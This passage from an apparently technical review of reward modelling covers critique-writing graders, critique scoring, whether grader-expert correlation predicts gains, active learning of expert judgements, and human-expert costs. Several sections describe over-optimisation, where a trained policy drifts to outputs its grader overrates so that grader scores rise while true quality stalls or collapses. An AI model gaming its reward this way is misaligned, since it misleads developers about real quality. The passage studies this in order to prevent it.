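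Critiques written by people provide further evidence. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that compare two answers, write a critique and then pick the better answer. Developers usually reward such a grader for picking the same answer as a person, but with only two answers to choose from, it can do so for a bad reason. In one of the paper's examples, the grader calls two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct and prefers the better organised one. The human reviewer preferred the same account because the other contained historical errors.

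Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing the graders' critiques with human ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it picked the right answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 34%. These percentages are approximate because a language model made the comparisons, and it had been checked on only 49 examples.

They then gave a grader extra reward when it picked the right answer and its critique shared its main points with the human critique. This made two small graders more accurate than training on the choices alone did. Both versions wrote critiques before they chose, so extra reasoning can't explain the improvement, though it might in Ye and Benton's comparison.

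Human critiques are expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to make a small number go further. They had 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a choice. From the critiques, a helper model learned to list the points that a good critique of any two answers should cover. It checked the grader's critique against this list and scored it by

critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

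where m is the number of points the critique gets right, u the number it leaves out and e the number it gets wrong. A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had left out the wrong point too, it would score 6/8, or 0.75, so silence costs less than a mistake.

The list also helps when every attempt by the grader picks the wrong answer. The attempts then all get the same reward, so the grader learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues show the grader which points it missed or got wrong, but not which answer was better, and let it try again. If it now picks the right answer, it trains on that attempt. On seven tests, their graders beat graders trained on choices alone and graders trained with earlier methods of using human critiques. The tests measure whether a grader picks the better of two answers, not how long a policy could train against it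 before over-optimising.

### What correlation predicts

Before each round of training, a developer wants to know whether a grader is good enough to train against. Ye and Benton derive an estimate of this from the effect of a single training step.

Here an output's advantage is simply its score minus the average for the same prompt. As an approximation, training changes the probability of each output by

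change in probability = η × probability × grader's advantage

where η is the size of the step. To find the change in the expected expert score, one multiplies each change in probability by the expert's score for that output and adds up the results. The grader's advantages average zero, so subtracting the expert's average from each expert score makes no difference, and the sum becomes

change in expert score = η × average of (grader's advantage × expert's advantage)

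This average is the covariance between the two sets of scores. It equals their correlation times both standard deviations, so a small step should raise the expert score whenever the correlation is positive.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write any of four stories, and η is 0.01:

| Story | Grader's advantage | Expert's score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −15 | 50 | 21.25% |
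| B | −5 | 65 | 23.75% |
| C | +5 | 60 | 26.25% |
| D | +15 | 75 | 28.75% |

The expected expert score rises from 62.5 to 63.4, although the grader has put B and C in the wrong order. If the expert had given D only 40, the grader would have badly overrated that one story, the correlation would be negative, and the step would lower the expected score by 0.4.

Training itself tends to weaken the correlation between the grader's scores and the expert's. Suppose the grader's score is the expert's score plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 points. At first, the expert's scores for stories on the same topic have a standard deviation of 8 points, mostly because some stories are incoherent, and the correlation is 8/√(8² + 6²), or 0.8. Training soon removes the incoherent stories, because the expert and the grader both mark them down. If the standard deviation of the expert's scores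 then drops to 3 points, the correlation falls to 3/√(3² + 6²), or 0.45, even though the grader is as accurate as before. If the training method rescales the grader's advantages to a fixed spread, as is commonly done, the expected gain per step falls by about four-fifths.

As with users' ratings, independent errors in the grader's scores would only slow progress. But the correlation can become negative once the policy moves towards unfamiliar outputs that the grader overrates.

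In the experiments, the correlation was useful for choosing between similar graders, such as two rubrics, but less reliable for predicting whether the expert's scores would improve. Those scores sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive, and a version of the estimate based on the model's gradients overwhelmingly predicted improvement even during declines. Ye and Benton suspect that quality can collapse much faster than it improves. A policy that starts to ramble or switch languages can lose in a few steps what it took hundreds to gain, and an estimate based on its current outputs gives little warning.

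Correlation is also expensive to measure, because a clear estimate takes on the order of 1,000 expert judgements, or $50,000 at $50 each. The rubric method used most of its judgements to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation, while each rubric drew on only ten.

### Choosing which outputs the expert explains

Ye and Benton tested whether active learning could find better judgements to put in the grader's prompt. From a pool of about 100 outputs, they chose the few examples in three ways:

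- at random
- by variance, taking the outputs whose grades varied most, relative to their average, when the cheap grader scored them ten times
- by disagreement, taking the outputs with the largest difference between the grader's advantage and the expert's.

Neither selection rule gave graders better agreement with the expert than random selection did, either at the start or after the policy had trained. Two prompts written from the same judgements differed more from each other than the selection rules did on average.

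This result is narrower than it may seem. A prompt had room for only five to ten judgements, and chance differences in how the model wrote a rubric could easily hide a small benefit. Choosing by disagreement also requires the expert to judge the whole pool first, so it could have improved the rubric but not reduced the number of judgements the expert had to make. Selection has most to offer for rare failures, but a pool of 100 will seldom contain one that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

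More importantly, Ye and Benton didn't test selection with fine-tuning, the method that worked best and used the most judgements. A selection rule that cut its 7,500 judgements by a third would save $125,000, while choosing better examples for a rubric would save almost nothing. Still, the result adds to the evidence from preference pairs that a model's uncertainty is often a poor guide to which examples to label.

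Two years earlier, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had tested selection with a fine-tuned grader in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, though with a single round of feedback. Their policy, Llama-2 7B, wrote four answers to each of 16,800 prompts. Acting as the expert, GPT explained and scored between 400 and 4,800 of the answers. They trained a grader on these judgements to score the rest, then trained the policy once, with DPO, on the best and worst answer to each prompt.

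They chose the answers for GPT either at random or by a k-centre rule, which spreads the choices as widely as possible. One version of the rule spread them over the prompts, and the other over prompts and answers together. The table shows the change in percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, and MMLU, the test of general knowledge, with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Expert judgements | AlpacaEval 2: random | Spread over prompts | Spread over prompts and answers | MMLU: random | Spread over prompts | Spread over prompts and answers |
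|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.54 | −0.83 | −0.90 | −0.04 |
| 1,200 | +1.42 | +0.85 | +0.99 | +0.62 | +0.79 | +1.02 |
| 1,700 | +1.18 | +1.33 | +1.24 | +1.00 | +1.26 | +1.38 |
| 4,800 | +0.86 | +0.82 | +0.73 | +1.20 | +1.54 | +1.54 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that active learning gives further gains. On MMLU it scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few tenths of a point, but results typically varied by about half a point between training runs. It had no consistent advantage on AlpacaEval 2. MMLU is also an odd test of a grader for chatbot answers, since it mostly measures what the policy already knew.

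Two other results fit better with the later work. With 1,700 judgements, training the policy directly on GPT's scores improved it by less than 0.1 points, so it was worth training a grader to label the remaining answers. As the number of judgements rose from 1,200 to 4,800, the grader became more accurate on held-out judgements, but the policy's gain on AlpacaEval 2 shrank. Chen and colleagues compare this to over-optimisation, which they could not correct because they never collected feedback on the trained policy's answers.

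### Whether it would work with human experts

Nobody appears to have repeated Ye and Benton's experiment with human experts, but the loop itself has worked with people before. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes projects from 2020 and 2022 in which people judged the updated policy's outputs and developers retrained the reward model on those judgements. It calls this effective but expensive. We don't yet know whether written feedback from people would reduce the cost as much as Opus's did.

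There are reasons to expect a smaller saving with human specialists. The stand-in expert is one model with one set of instructions, so it is probably more consistent than a group of specialists, some of whom may praise a plan for a feature that others criticise. Haiku and its stand-in expert also come from the same company and may share preferences, which would make the expert easier to imitate. This might partly explain why the uncorrected grader did so much better on plans than on stories. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

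*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test with people. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. A copy of the original model, which was never updated, graded the plans using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. Then 25 machine learning experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. Each goal was judged by three experts, who spent up to 45 minutes each on it, for a total of 225 hours.

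The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. They judged these plans more thorough and more likely to succeed, but more feasible in only 36% of comparisons. The grader had not penalised unnecessary complexity. The overall preference shows that a policy can improve by human standards even when its grader is never updated with fresh feedback, if training stops early enough. After about 120 steps, the grader's scores kept rising while those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer kept pace, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

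They also compared the experts' verdicts with the majority verdict of three leading models, and the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30. The models' verdicts were good enough to show which policy was better on average but were unreliable for any single plan, and an expert in Ye and Benton's loop would have to explain single plans. A grader that has learned to imitate Opus may therefore still imitate a human researcher poorly.

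Even the smallest replication with people would be expensive. The first 3,000 judgements of research plans, at 45 minutes each, would take 2,250 hours, ten times as long as Goel and colleagues' whole study. At Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, they would cost about $250,000. Each update would add 1,500 judgements, which would cost about $125,000 and take twenty full-time experts about a week and a half. The developer could shorten the wait by having the experts write critiques without scores, which worked just as well for stories, or by starting the next policy from the original model while the experts work.
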